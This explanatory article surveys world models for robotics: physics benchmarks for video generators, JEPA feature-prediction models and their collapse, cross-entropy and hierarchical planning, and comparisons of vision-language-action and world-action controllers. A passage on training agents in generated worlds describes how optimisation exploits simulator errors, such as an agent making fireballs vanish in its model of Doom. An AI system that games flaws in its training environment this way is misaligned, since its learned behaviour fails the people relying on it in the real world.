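In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) created a harder test called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 physical events, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes, twice each from three angles. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that opening, usually with a text description, and must generate the next five seconds.

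The score measures how well the generated video matches the real one in where things moved, when they moved, how much movement there was in each place and the pixels themselves. The location measure is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. If each video shows movement in 100 pixels and 50 of them are the same, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Two recordings of the same real event differ slightly, so a score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as well as those recordings match each other. The best model in January 2025 scored 29.5. A model's score had no clear relation to how realistic its videos looked.

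In their June 2026 paper *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues checked the benchmark itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the event. They corrected both problems, adapted the prompts to each model and gave every video equal weight in the score. They then tested six models, three of them open.

| Model | Parameters (open models) | Physics-IQ Verified |
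|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 8.3 billion | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | | 26.5 |
| P-Video | | 25.3 |

Of the three open models, the smallest scored highest, which shows that adding parameters doesn't reliably produce better physics. The models also differ in data and design, so the result isn't evidence that size hurts. Using a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to expand the prompts for Cosmos 3 Nano raised its score by only about one point.

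Scores for Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, also varied with the test date and the prompts. Under the original scoring and prompts, one run in October 2025 reached 42.8, well above the leading score of 29.5 in January. In April 2026 the same test gave 12.7. Rewritten prompts raised this to 25.3, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement, which the benchmark counts as movement in the scene. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the decline with further runs but did not explain it. The October result suggests that video models had made progress in 2025 and that the table understates what the best of them could do.

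Physics-IQ also penalises a video that shows a plausible outcome different from the one filmed. Other tests avoid this by checking for mistakes instead. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), experts examined videos from five leading models and found at least one visible error of contact, force, timing or causality in 83.3 percent of videos showing the action from outside and 93.5 percent of those from a first-person view, which is the view a robot's camera usually has. This test is strict, because a video with one small error counts the same as one in which a mug passes through a table.

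*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) uses AI models to write and answer questions about what a video should show. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics. Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. Both did much better overall than the two open models in the test. So the best video models are much more reliable at showing a mug when asked for one than at showing what happens when it tips.

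All these tests came before Genie 4, which may do better. The survey *World Models* concludes that video models learn regularities that go along with physics, such as that things usually fall, but that nothing forces them to obey physical laws. It suggests adding physical rules, building on a three-dimensional representation of the scene, or combining video models with conventional simulators, all of which would change the system design. A different training objective might also help. A mug slipping through the edge of a tray changes few pixels, so training penalizes that error only slightly. Nobody has yet separated these possibilities for large video models as cleanly as Kang and colleagues did for small ones.

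### Training an agent in a generated world

Google DeepMind has tested its game-playing agent SIMA in worlds generated by Genie. SIMA received instructions such as "open the blue door" and sent keyboard and mouse actions to Genie 2, which generated the results. In later tests with Genie 3, the world model received SIMA's actions but not its goal, so it could not simply generate the result SIMA had been instructed to achieve. This tests an agent better than giving the world model a caption that describes the intended result.

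Driving is the most prominent practical use. Waymo adopted Genie 3 for a specialised driving simulator in February 2026, according to the Free Press Journal, which cites Wikipedia. Simulation is attractive here because dangerous events are rare on real roads and too risky to stage. Waymo's use of the model doesn't show how accurate it is, but driving companies can check this by starting the simulator from the first frames of a recorded drive, giving it the car's actual steering and braking, and comparing the generated video with the recording.

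This check works only for what the car did. If the simulated car brakes one second earlier, no recording shows how the cyclist ahead would have reacted. Developers use a simulator to test such alternatives. Simulations of robots that handle objects are easier to check, because a developer can put a mug back and try another movement with the real robot.

Errors in a generated world matter more when an agent trains in it than when a person watches it. Suppose a real robot succeeds 40 percent of the time when it lifts a wet mug quickly and 90 percent when it lifts it slowly. A simulator could produce videos that look almost perfect and still make wet mugs a little too easy to grip. In that simulator, the quick lift might succeed 95 percent of the time and the slow lift still 90 percent. Training will then favour the quick lift, and the real robot will drop most of the wet mugs it lifts.

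Training also tends to find such errors, because it searches for whatever works best in the simulator. Suppose 1,000 ways of lifting the mug each succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The method that looks best would appear to succeed about 82 percent of the time, even though it is no better than the others. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent similarly exploited errors in its model of Doom when it found movements that made fireballs vanish.

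TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) makes the same objection to Genie 3, in whose worlds people sometimes appeared to walk backward. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. If wet mugs never slipped in the simulation, unlimited practice would only reinforce the wrong grip. That would limit the value of the "infinite playground" that Google DeepMind says its robot experiment with Genie 4 opens up.

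Developers can reduce the problem by varying the simulated physics, so that a method has to work with both slippery and dry mugs. They can also train several world models and distrust any method that succeeds in only one, although models trained on the same videos may share mistakes. The most reliable check is to repeat the agent's successful actions in the real environment, as Li and colleagues did for text simulators. For the mug, a few dozen real lifts would expose a grip that works 95 percent of the time in simulation but 40 percent of the time in the kitchen, and recordings of the failures would be useful training data for the world model.

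## World models that predict abstract features, and planning with them

A video generator uses much of its compute to generate details that a robot doesn't need for planning. A world model can avoid this by predicting features instead of pixels. An encoder turns the current frame into features, and the model predicts the features that the same encoder would produce from the next frame. LeCun proposed this approach, JEPA, in 2022.

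The main argument for predicting abstract features instead of pixels is that some details of a scene are unpredictable, and a model can leave them out of its features. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. Training penalises a pixel-predicting model for every misplaced blade, so the model spends capacity on the grass. A feature-predicting model can ignore the grass and still represent the path of a moving object.

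A small experiment supports this. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a feature-predicting model for Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The model succeeded in 96 percent of trials, but in 86 percent when it was also trained to reconstruct the pixels of each frame. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign that reconstructing pixels helped.

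### The training objective and collapse

A JEPA world model consists of an encoder and a predictor:

z_t = encoder(frame_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = predictor(z_t, action_t)

error = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted features ẑ and the actual features z of the next frame. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce this error, which can lead to collapse, where the encoder gives every frame the same features. If every feature is 0.7, for example, the predictor only has to output 0.7 for each one and the error is zero. A mug in the sink and a mug in pieces on the floor then have identical features, so the model is useless for planning. This can't happen to a model that predicts pixels, because its target is the real frame, which training can't change.

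V-JEPA 2 uses a common remedy, a second copy of the encoder that produces the targets. Training doesn't adjust this copy directly. Its weights slowly follow those of the main encoder:

θ_target ← m·θ_target + (1 − m)·θ

With m = 0.999, for example, each training step moves the copy a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder, so training can't simply pull the targets towards the predictions. This usually works, but identical features for every input would still give an error of zero. Maes and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't generally minimise any well-defined objective and that researchers have a limited theoretical understanding of why it works.

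Developers can also take a pretrained encoder and freeze it. DINO-WM, a world model from 2024, does this with DINOv2, an encoder trained on about 142 million still images. DINOv2's features can't collapse because they never change, but the predictor can use only the information those features contain.

LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and adds a penalty, SIGReg, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. SIGReg pushes the features of many frames to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Checking this directly is hard when each frame has 192 features, so the method draws 1,024 random directions and projects each frame's features onto each one, which gives a single number per frame and direction. For each direction, it measures how far these numbers are from a standard bell curve, then averages over all directions. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that two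 distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction.

For each direction, the test compares two functions of a variable t:

φ(t) = average of e^(i·t·h) over all frames, and e^(−t²/2)

The second function describes the bell curve. It is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. If the features collapse so that every h is 0, φ(t) is 1 everywhere, and the gap between the functions is large. The penalty adds up the squared gaps. The full objective is the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, and λ is the only setting that needs careful tuning. Success on Push-T stayed above 80 percent for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2. PLDM, an earlier model that also learns its encoder from scratch, reached 78 percent with an objective that has seven terms and six adjustable weights.

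SIGReg doesn't prevent every kind of collapse. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, found another kind when they trained on DROID, a public collection of robot recordings in which the scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. An encoder can represent the room and leave out the robot's arm. Its features then vary between clips, which satisfies SIGReg, but barely change within a clip, which makes them easy to predict. A planner can't use these features to choose between movements, because the model makes the same prediction for all of them. Plans made with this model scored zero. The researchers solved the problem by adding a small network trained to infer, from the features of two successive frames, which action the robot took between them, which is possible only if the features include the arm.

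### Planning with the cross-entropy method

To plan in feature space, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as a photo of the mug in the sink. It then goes through these steps:

1. Encode the current frame and the goal picture.
2. Propose many sequences of actions.
3. Roll each sequence forward with the predictor, without generating any pictures.
4. Keep the sequences whose final features are closest to those of the goal.
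5. Propose new sequences similar to these, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Carry out the first action or the first few, take a new camera frame and start again.

The cross-entropy method is the usual way to do steps 2 to 5. It draws each action from a bell curve and keeps the best few sequences, called elites. The next round's bell curves take their mean and spread from the elites.

Suppose a gripper is holding a mug, and the goal is 10 centimetres to the right. The robot plans two movements, and the model predicts that the mug will end up at their sum. In this simplified example, the mug's position is the only feature, so the method scores each plan by its squared distance from the goal, (sum − 10)². In the first round, it draws six plans from bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and keeps the two with the lowest scores.

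| Round 1: movements (cm) | Sum | Cost | Round 2: movements (cm) | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2 (elite) | 9 | 1 | 6, 4 (elite) | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 4 (elite) | 7 | 9 | 7, 2 (elite) | 9 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 36 | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 |
| −3, 4 | 1 | 81 | 8, 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 2, −5 | −3 | 169 | 5, 2 | 7 | 9 |
| −6, −1 | −7 | 289 | 3, 3 | 6 | 16 |

The elites of the first round have means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, so the second round searches a much smaller region. The elites of that round have means of 6.5 and 3, a plan that takes the mug to 9.5 centimetres. The robot carries out the first movement. If the mug slips and moves only 5 centimetres instead of 6.5, the next frame shows this, and the next plan covers the remaining 5 centimetres.

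Real planners try far more action sequences. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 sequences in each of up to 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time. Each sequence takes five predictions, so a single plan can take 45,000, and each prediction has to take little compute. LeWorldModel represents each frame with 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which keeps separate features for every patch of the image.

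### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

Recordings of robots are scarce, so Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns mostly from ordinary video. In the first stage, Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions. They hid parts of each clip and trained the encoder and a predictor together to predict the features of the hidden parts. In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from the robot dataset DROID. These recordings contained camera frames and the gripper's position, but not the robot's task or whether it succeeded. The encoder and both predictors are transformers, so V-JEPA 2 differs from a language model in its training objective and system design, but not in its network type.

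V-JEPA 2 turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, which consists of 196,608 numbers, into 360,448 numbers, so its abstract features are larger than the picture. It is still much faster than a video generator because its predictor is fairly small and needs only one pass per step, while a diffusion model refines each frame over many passes.

The model learned something about human behaviour in the first stage. Assran and colleagues added a small classifier and tested whether it could predict the next action in videos of people cooking, each cut off one second before the action. Its top five predictions included the correct action 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system, which had 8 billion parameters. At the same image resolution, V-JEPA 2's score rose from 32.7 percent with 300 million parameters to 38.0 percent with a billion.

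The researchers then tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had fine-tuned on all of DROID. Such a model maps images and instructions directly to movements. The table shows success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
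|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data. But for picking up and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of three stages: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination and the object in its final position. The planner worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps and then switched to the next, so a person had already solved the part of the problem that takes foresight. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

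Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, after fine-tuning it on the same robot data. It succeeded at 80 percent of reaching tasks but never picked up and placed an object. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many possible movements. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because Cosmos could have searched more thoroughly with more computing power.

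### Which design choices matter

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time. With networks of equal size, DINO encoders, which learned from still images, led to clearly better plans than V-JEPA encoders, which learned from video. The researchers think this is because DINO separates objects more sharply, so moving a mug changes the features of only a few patches. If so, training on a vast amount of video isn't enough to produce the best features for handling objects.

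Proprioception helped too. Without it, a simulated arm got close to its goal and then swung back and forth, because the last small movements hardly changed the picture's features. The predictor also needed at least two frames, since speed can't be judged from a single frame. Three frames worked best for simulated tasks and five for real recordings. Longer histories made results worse, partly because fewer clips were long enough to train on.

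In simulation, neither a larger encoder nor a deeper predictor improved planning. On DROID's real recordings, both consistently improved it, as did more training data, so compute and data were still limits there. LeWorldModel's success on Push-T, a simulated task, fell from 96 to 87 percent when Maes and colleagues gave it a larger predictor. Replacing its transformer encoder with a convolutional network made little difference, with success at 94 percent.

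Terver and colleagues combined the best choices into one model. They measured how closely its planned actions matched those recorded from a real robot arm, and it scored 48.2, compared with 42.9 for V-JEPA 2 and 39.4 for DINO-WM. In a simulated kitchen, it was better than V-JEPA 2 at reaching for objects. It was slightly worse at placing them (30.7 against 33.1 percent), but that difference is well within the margin of error.

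The study also found that models could predict long sequences of actions faithfully and still plan badly. LeWorldModel, for example, planned worse than PLDM in a simple simulation where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, although probes could read the agent's position as accurately from LeWorldModel's features as from PLDM's. LeWorldModel's features contained the necessary information, so the fault probably lay in the predictor or the planner.

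Predicting features doesn't solve the averaging problem that blurred early video models. The predictors in these models give a single answer, so if a mug could tip either way, the predicted features lie between the two outcomes and may describe neither. The encoder can avoid this error by leaving out whatever is unpredictable, which is useful for blades of grass but not for the direction in which a mug falls. Terver and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that their test environments are mostly deterministic and that replanning corrects some errors.

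### Planning through subgoals

Planners of this kind work well over short distances, but their success rate drops sharply over longer ones. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on Push-T. It succeeded 94.5 percent of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 3.5 percent of the time when the goal was 75 steps away.

Longer plans are harder partly because prediction errors build up and partly because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With five options at each decision, there are 3,125 possible plans for five decisions and about 30 billion for 15. An action that makes the scene look more like the goal picture can also be the wrong one. Suppose the goal picture shows the gripper holding the mug over the sink, while the mug is still on the table. Moving the empty gripper to the sink makes the scene look more like the goal, whereas moving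 it to the mug makes the scene look less like the goal at first. A planner that can't look far enough ahead will therefore move the gripper to the sink without the mug.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses this by changing the system design. Its system, HWM, has two predictors that use the same features. One predicts the result of each small movement. The other predicts further ahead from a "macro-action", a short code that summarises a series of movements. An upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for a lower planner. For the mug, the subgoal might be the gripper closed around the handle. The lower planner then only has to solve a short problem, in which getting closer to the target picture is usually the right move.

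The researchers tested HWM on a real robot arm that received only a picture of the final goal. The lower predictor had the same design and training data as the single-level planner, which followed the V-JEPA 2 recipe. They ran 50 trials for each object and 35 with drawers.

| Task | Single-level planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
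| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that system design limited these planners. The V-JEPA 2 planner failed completely at picking up and placing objects unless a person supplied pictures of intermediate goals, and adding a second planning level largely removed the need for those pictures. The second level adds parameters, but on Push-T, single-level planners with as many parameters still did worse than HWM. When the Push-T goal was 75 steps away, the second level raised DINO-WM's success rate from 17 to 61 percent. HWM also needed as little as a third of the computation for planning.

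Prediction errors help to explain the gain. The lower predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the upper predictor was better from about 1.5 seconds because it reached that point in one step, while the lower one needed many. The macro-actions also helped. In a maze task, success fell from 95 to 52 percent when the upper planner searched over full lists of small movements instead of these short codes. HWM's failures on the real arm came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, and the researchers suspect that its coarse subgoals leave out details needed for precise movements.

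LeCun is a co-author of all these JEPA studies except FF-JEPA, which comes from Masip and colleagues at KU Leuven and supports the same conclusion with a different design. They added a network to LeWorldModel that predicts from the current state where a successful attempt would be 25 steps later, and the planner uses this prediction as its subgoal. On Push-T, the only task tested, success at 75 steps rose from 3.5 to 91.8 percent, and the system no longer needed a goal picture. But the added network had learned from thousands of successful attempts at this task, so it already contained the goal. A robot using this method would need new demonstrations for each new job, although 200 good ones gave 76 percent success from random starting positions, compared with 82 percent for the full set. The results are preliminary.

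### A different set of features for each level

HWM's two levels use the same features, so the upper level has to predict details that hardly matter for a long-range plan. H-JEPA gives each level its own encoder, which turns the features from the level below into more abstract ones. In the simulated tests, each level also predicted twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. Zhang and colleagues trained all levels together and used SIGReg to prevent collapse at each one.

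The clearest gain came in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. Each planner had the same compute limit and attempted 50 tasks with each of three separately trained models.

| Number of levels | Success in AntMaze |
|---|---|
| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

The three-level planner also used less compute than the single-level one, so giving the single-level planner more compute would have been a poor substitute for adding levels. The drop at four levels may be due to chance, since the standard errors are 3.5 points for three levels and 7.7 for four.

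Probes showed that each higher level kept less information about the position of the robot's legs, while its place in the maze remained easy to read. This improved the planner's measure of distance. In the lowest level's features, almost every place away from the goal seemed equally far from it, so the planner had little guidance. In the higher levels' features, the distance increased gradually along the corridors.

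To separate the effect of these features from that of planning in stages, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same code, data and training settings as H-JEPA, but with one set of features for all levels. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded 73 percent of the time in AntMaze, nearly twice as often as this version. The researchers also tested a single-level planner that used the top level's features only to measure distance to the goal, and it succeeded 22 percent of the time. Neither the features nor planning in stages came close to H-JEPA's success rate without the other.

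Separate features helped less in other tasks. They had a moderate advantage over the one-space version in a task with a simulated arm and a cube, and almost none in Push-T or a simulation with four rooms. The higher levels discarded details only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, as in AntMaze, where the legs swing quickly while the body moves slowly through the maze. In the object-handling datasets, everything changed at similar speeds, and the higher levels kept nearly all the information. A gripper and the mug it carries also move together, so a kitchen robot might benefit more from planning in stages than from separate features.

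In Push-T, two levels did at least as well as one, but three levels performed poorly even with the most planning compute. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to short training episodes. A three-level model needs clips of at least 61 steps, and Push-T episodes average 125, so it trained on 58 percent as many examples as the single-level model. A four-level model trained on 14 percent as many. The one-space version also got worse at three levels, which fits a shortage of data better than a fault in the separate features. Training on longer Push-T episodes would test this explanation. If it is correct, a better design can create a new data limit, because higher levels need long, unbroken recordings.

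The kind of data matters too. In another AntMaze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of a model on different recordings. The planner succeeded 67 percent of the time when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from walks towards a goal, but 2 percent when they swapped the datasets.

Most of these tests were far simpler than working in a kitchen. The camera and background stayed the same, and the image encoders were about 200 times smaller than V-JEPA 2's. Terver and colleagues found that larger models help on real recordings but not in simulation, so the AntMaze results can't show how much of the hierarchy's advantage would remain if both designs used large networks on a real robot. The results also don't cover liquids or slippery objects.

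Zhang and colleagues trained a two-level H-JEPA on DROID, a step towards real scenes. Its plans followed the recorded paths of a robot's gripper more closely than the plans from the single-level model or the one-space version, and they took less compute than the single-level model's. But the test used only 16 clips, and no robot carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the gripper would have picked anything up. The researchers list controlling a physical robot as a next step.

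## Acting: robot controllers built on language models and on world models

V-JEPA 2's planner tests many possible movements in its world model before the robot makes one. Most robot controllers skip this search and use a policy that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", directly into the next movements. Developers build such policies in four main ways, which differ mostly in what the network learns before it controls a robot.

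| Route | Inputs | Outputs | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images, instruction, usually joint positions | Next movements | Images and text, then robot demonstrations |
| World-action model | The same | Next movements, often with future video | Video, then robot demonstrations |
| Policy trained inside a world model | Images or features, sometimes a task | Next movements | Recordings of actions and their results, then practice inside the model |
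| Policy trained from scratch on physical interaction | Several kinds of input | Next movements | Recordings of people's activities, then about an hour of robot data per task |

### Adding movements to a vision-language model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts as a language model that can also interpret images. It has already learned what mugs and sinks look like and what instructions mean. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, usually made by people steering the robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence's π series, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N models are built this way.

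Early VLAs such as Google's RT-2 produced movements as tokens. Suppose a gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right per step, and its developers divide that range into 256 bins, numbered from 0 to 255, left to right. A movement of 2 centimetres to the right falls in bin 179, and the model predicts that number as it would predict a word.

Newer models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1, add a smaller network called an action expert, which produces continuous values. It commonly learns by flow matching. Training mixes the correct movement a₁ with random noise a₀:

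a_t = t·a₁ + (1 − t)·a₀

The network has to predict the difference a₁ − a₀. If the correct movement is 2 centimetres and the noise is −1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.5, and the network should output 3. To act, the network starts from new noise and changes it in small steps, following its own predictions. With four steps, it might go from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2 centimetres. As in video diffusion, different noise can lead to different results, so the robot can pass a cereal box on the left or the right instead of averaging the two and steering into the box.

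The model usually outputs a chunk of several dozen movements. The robot carries these out before the model processes new images, or while it does so. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that training corrects only a VLA's actions. The VLA learns to copy how a person lifted a full mug, but it isn't trained to predict how the coffee will move.

### Predicting video along with movements

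A world-action model, or WAM, starts from a video generator. It splits the problem in two:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor predicts what the camera will see as the robot follows the instruction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which does the reverse of a world model by inferring which action would produce a given result. If the predicted video shows the gripper 2 centimetres higher, the inverse dynamics model should output a lift of 2 centimetres.

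This makes better use of scarce data, because any video of someone carrying a mug can improve the first factor and only the second needs recordings of a robot's movements. But some actions are hard to infer from pictures. For example, a gentle grip and a firm one can look identical until the mug starts to slip.

The robot maker 1X (2026) uses two models for its humanoid NEO. One generates a video of the task, and the other, an inverse dynamics model, translates the video into movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, instead trained one network with 14 billion parameters to produce both the video and the movements. Their system, NVIDIA's DreamZero, replaces its predicted frames with real camera frames after each chunk of movements, so errors in the video don't carry over into the next chunk. Most of its failures began with a wrong movement in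 the predicted video, which the robot then carried out.

DreamZero could also learn from video with no recorded actions. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved its progress on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42 percent in relative terms.

Generating video takes time, so some WAMs predict it only during training. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied one such recipe to vision-language models, image generators and video generators, none of them pretrained on robot data. The version with an image generator scored highest on a simulated two-arm benchmark, at 93.1 percent. The paper also cites a measurement for the video-based version, in which skipping the video made the model more than four times as fast. So a backbone, the pretrained network a policy starts from, can be useful without generating video while the robot acts.

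NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 blurs the distinction further, since it can interpret scenes, generate video and output joint angles. IT-Online's *NVIDIA launches open frontier foundation model for physical AI* (2026) reports that Cosmos 3 ranked first among open models on RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot policies. These rankings warrant some caution because, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to judge policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

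### Practising inside a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player, which practised inside its own world model, was an early example of the third route, and the Dreamer series of agents developed it further. Their world models predict rewards as well as the results of actions, and training favours actions that lead to a high return, the sum of later rewards:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The constant γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given when the mug reaches the sink. The return is 0.61 if this happens at step 51 and 0.37 if it happens at step 101, so the policy learns to be quick. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow the end of a rollout, so the policy can practise in short rollouts that end before prediction errors grow large.

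*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, an agent whose world model, a transformer, learned the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. The policy then practised only inside that model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of attempts.

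Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, takes the first route instead, to act in games. Its developers trained a Gemini model to turn screen images and instructions into keyboard and mouse actions. It roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA, which did not use Gemini, and could follow instructions in games it had not trained on. In an unfamiliar game, it could improve through practice, with Gemini proposing tasks and scoring the attempts. This is good evidence that an agent that acts in three-dimensional worlds can be built on a language model. But a robot's actions are less predictable than key presses, which have the same effect every time. For example, a gripper may close on a mug and fail to hold it.

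NVIDIA has built DreamDojo, a learned simulator for robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that NVIDIA first trained the model on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. Like the first Genie, it inferred the actions from changes between frames. The researchers then adapted it to particular robots. It can run for more than a minute at 10 frames per second, and developers can use it to test policies or plan movements.

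A world model can also help an existing policy choose between possible actions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight possible sequences of movements, and a world model picked the one with the best predicted result. This raised success from 65 to 77 percent on the main tasks and from 25 to 49 percent on variants with familiar types of objects. With new objects or motions, success was near zero with or without the world model. The world model can only pick from what the VLA proposes, so it can't help if, for example, none of the eight ways to grip an odd-shaped mug would work.

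### Starting from physical interaction

The company Generalist takes the fourth route. About 99 percent of the parameters in its model GEN-1 started from random values rather than from a language or video model, according to Generalist (2026). The company pretrained GEN-1 without robot data, on more than half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices that people used during everyday activities and work. GEN-1 then learned each task from about one hour of robot data.

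GEN-1 became known for a success rate of 99 percent, which is an average over three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining on Generalist's data, since the models in both have the same design as GEN-0, the company's previous model. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist increased data and compute but also changed the algorithms, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and improved how the model runs.

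GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of needing help, only about one in 70 million runs of that length would need none, so GEN-1 must need help much less often than that when packing blocks. But the robot may have made mistakes and corrected them itself. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks don't reach 99 percent. The figures don't measure how GEN-1 would do in an unfamiliar kitchen, or at a task for which it had no robot data.

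Generalist objects to choosing between VLAs and world models. It prefers to set a goal, such as 99 percent success after an hour of robot data, and combine whatever methods help reach it. Generalist thinks developers borrow knowledge from text and video because they lack recordings of physical interaction. It expects this shortage to end, and text and video to become unnecessary "crutches". It points to evidence that training from scratch always works better with enough data and compute.

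This is a reasonable bet for a company with half a million hours of recordings, but GEN-1 doesn't prove it right. Proving it would require a comparison with a language or video backbone trained on the same recordings. The models that averaged 19 percent don't provide that comparison, because they had no pretraining of any kind. Generalist hasn't ruled out world models. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* lists it among NVIDIA's partners in developing them.

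### Comparisons with the same robot and data

Commercial systems differ in robots, data and training, so comparing them reveals little about architecture. Three studies from 2026 kept the robot and its training data the same and changed the base model.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot, with the same batch size and number of training steps. They trained two versions of each VLA, one that started without any robot training and one that had already learned from thousands of hours of data from various robots. They tested every model in new places with new objects, 80 times on familiar tasks and 80 times on new ones such as ironing and untying shoelaces.

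*VioLA* (2026) compared two VLAs with a WAM called DiT4DiT on a humanoid robot, using the same data and training budget for all three. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared one VLA with one WAM in simulated kitchens. Both models trained on the same robot data and on about 1,850 hours of first-person video of people, with the hands labelled or tracked.

| Test | Measure | VLA | WAM |
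|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, familiar tasks | Average progress | Near 0%; 27.4% with extra robot data | 62.2% |
| Ye and colleagues, new tasks | Average progress | Under 1%; 16.3% with extra robot data | 39.5% |
| *VioLA*, handling objects | Success in 35 trials | 88.6% (GR00T N1.7); 45.7% (π0.5) | 25.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, simulated kitchens | Success in 240 trials | 43.8% | 45.4% |

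DreamZero's large lead in places where the robot had never been is the best evidence that learning from video helps a robot to generalise. But the lead is in task progress, which includes partly completed tasks. In a separate test on a single-arm robot, DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks (22.5 percent), compared with 5 (12.5 percent) for GR00T and 3 (7.5 percent) for π0.5. DreamZero also has 14 billion parameters, while π0, the predecessor of π0.5, has about 3 billion. Equal numbers of training steps therefore don't mean equal compute, and part of the lead may come from size.

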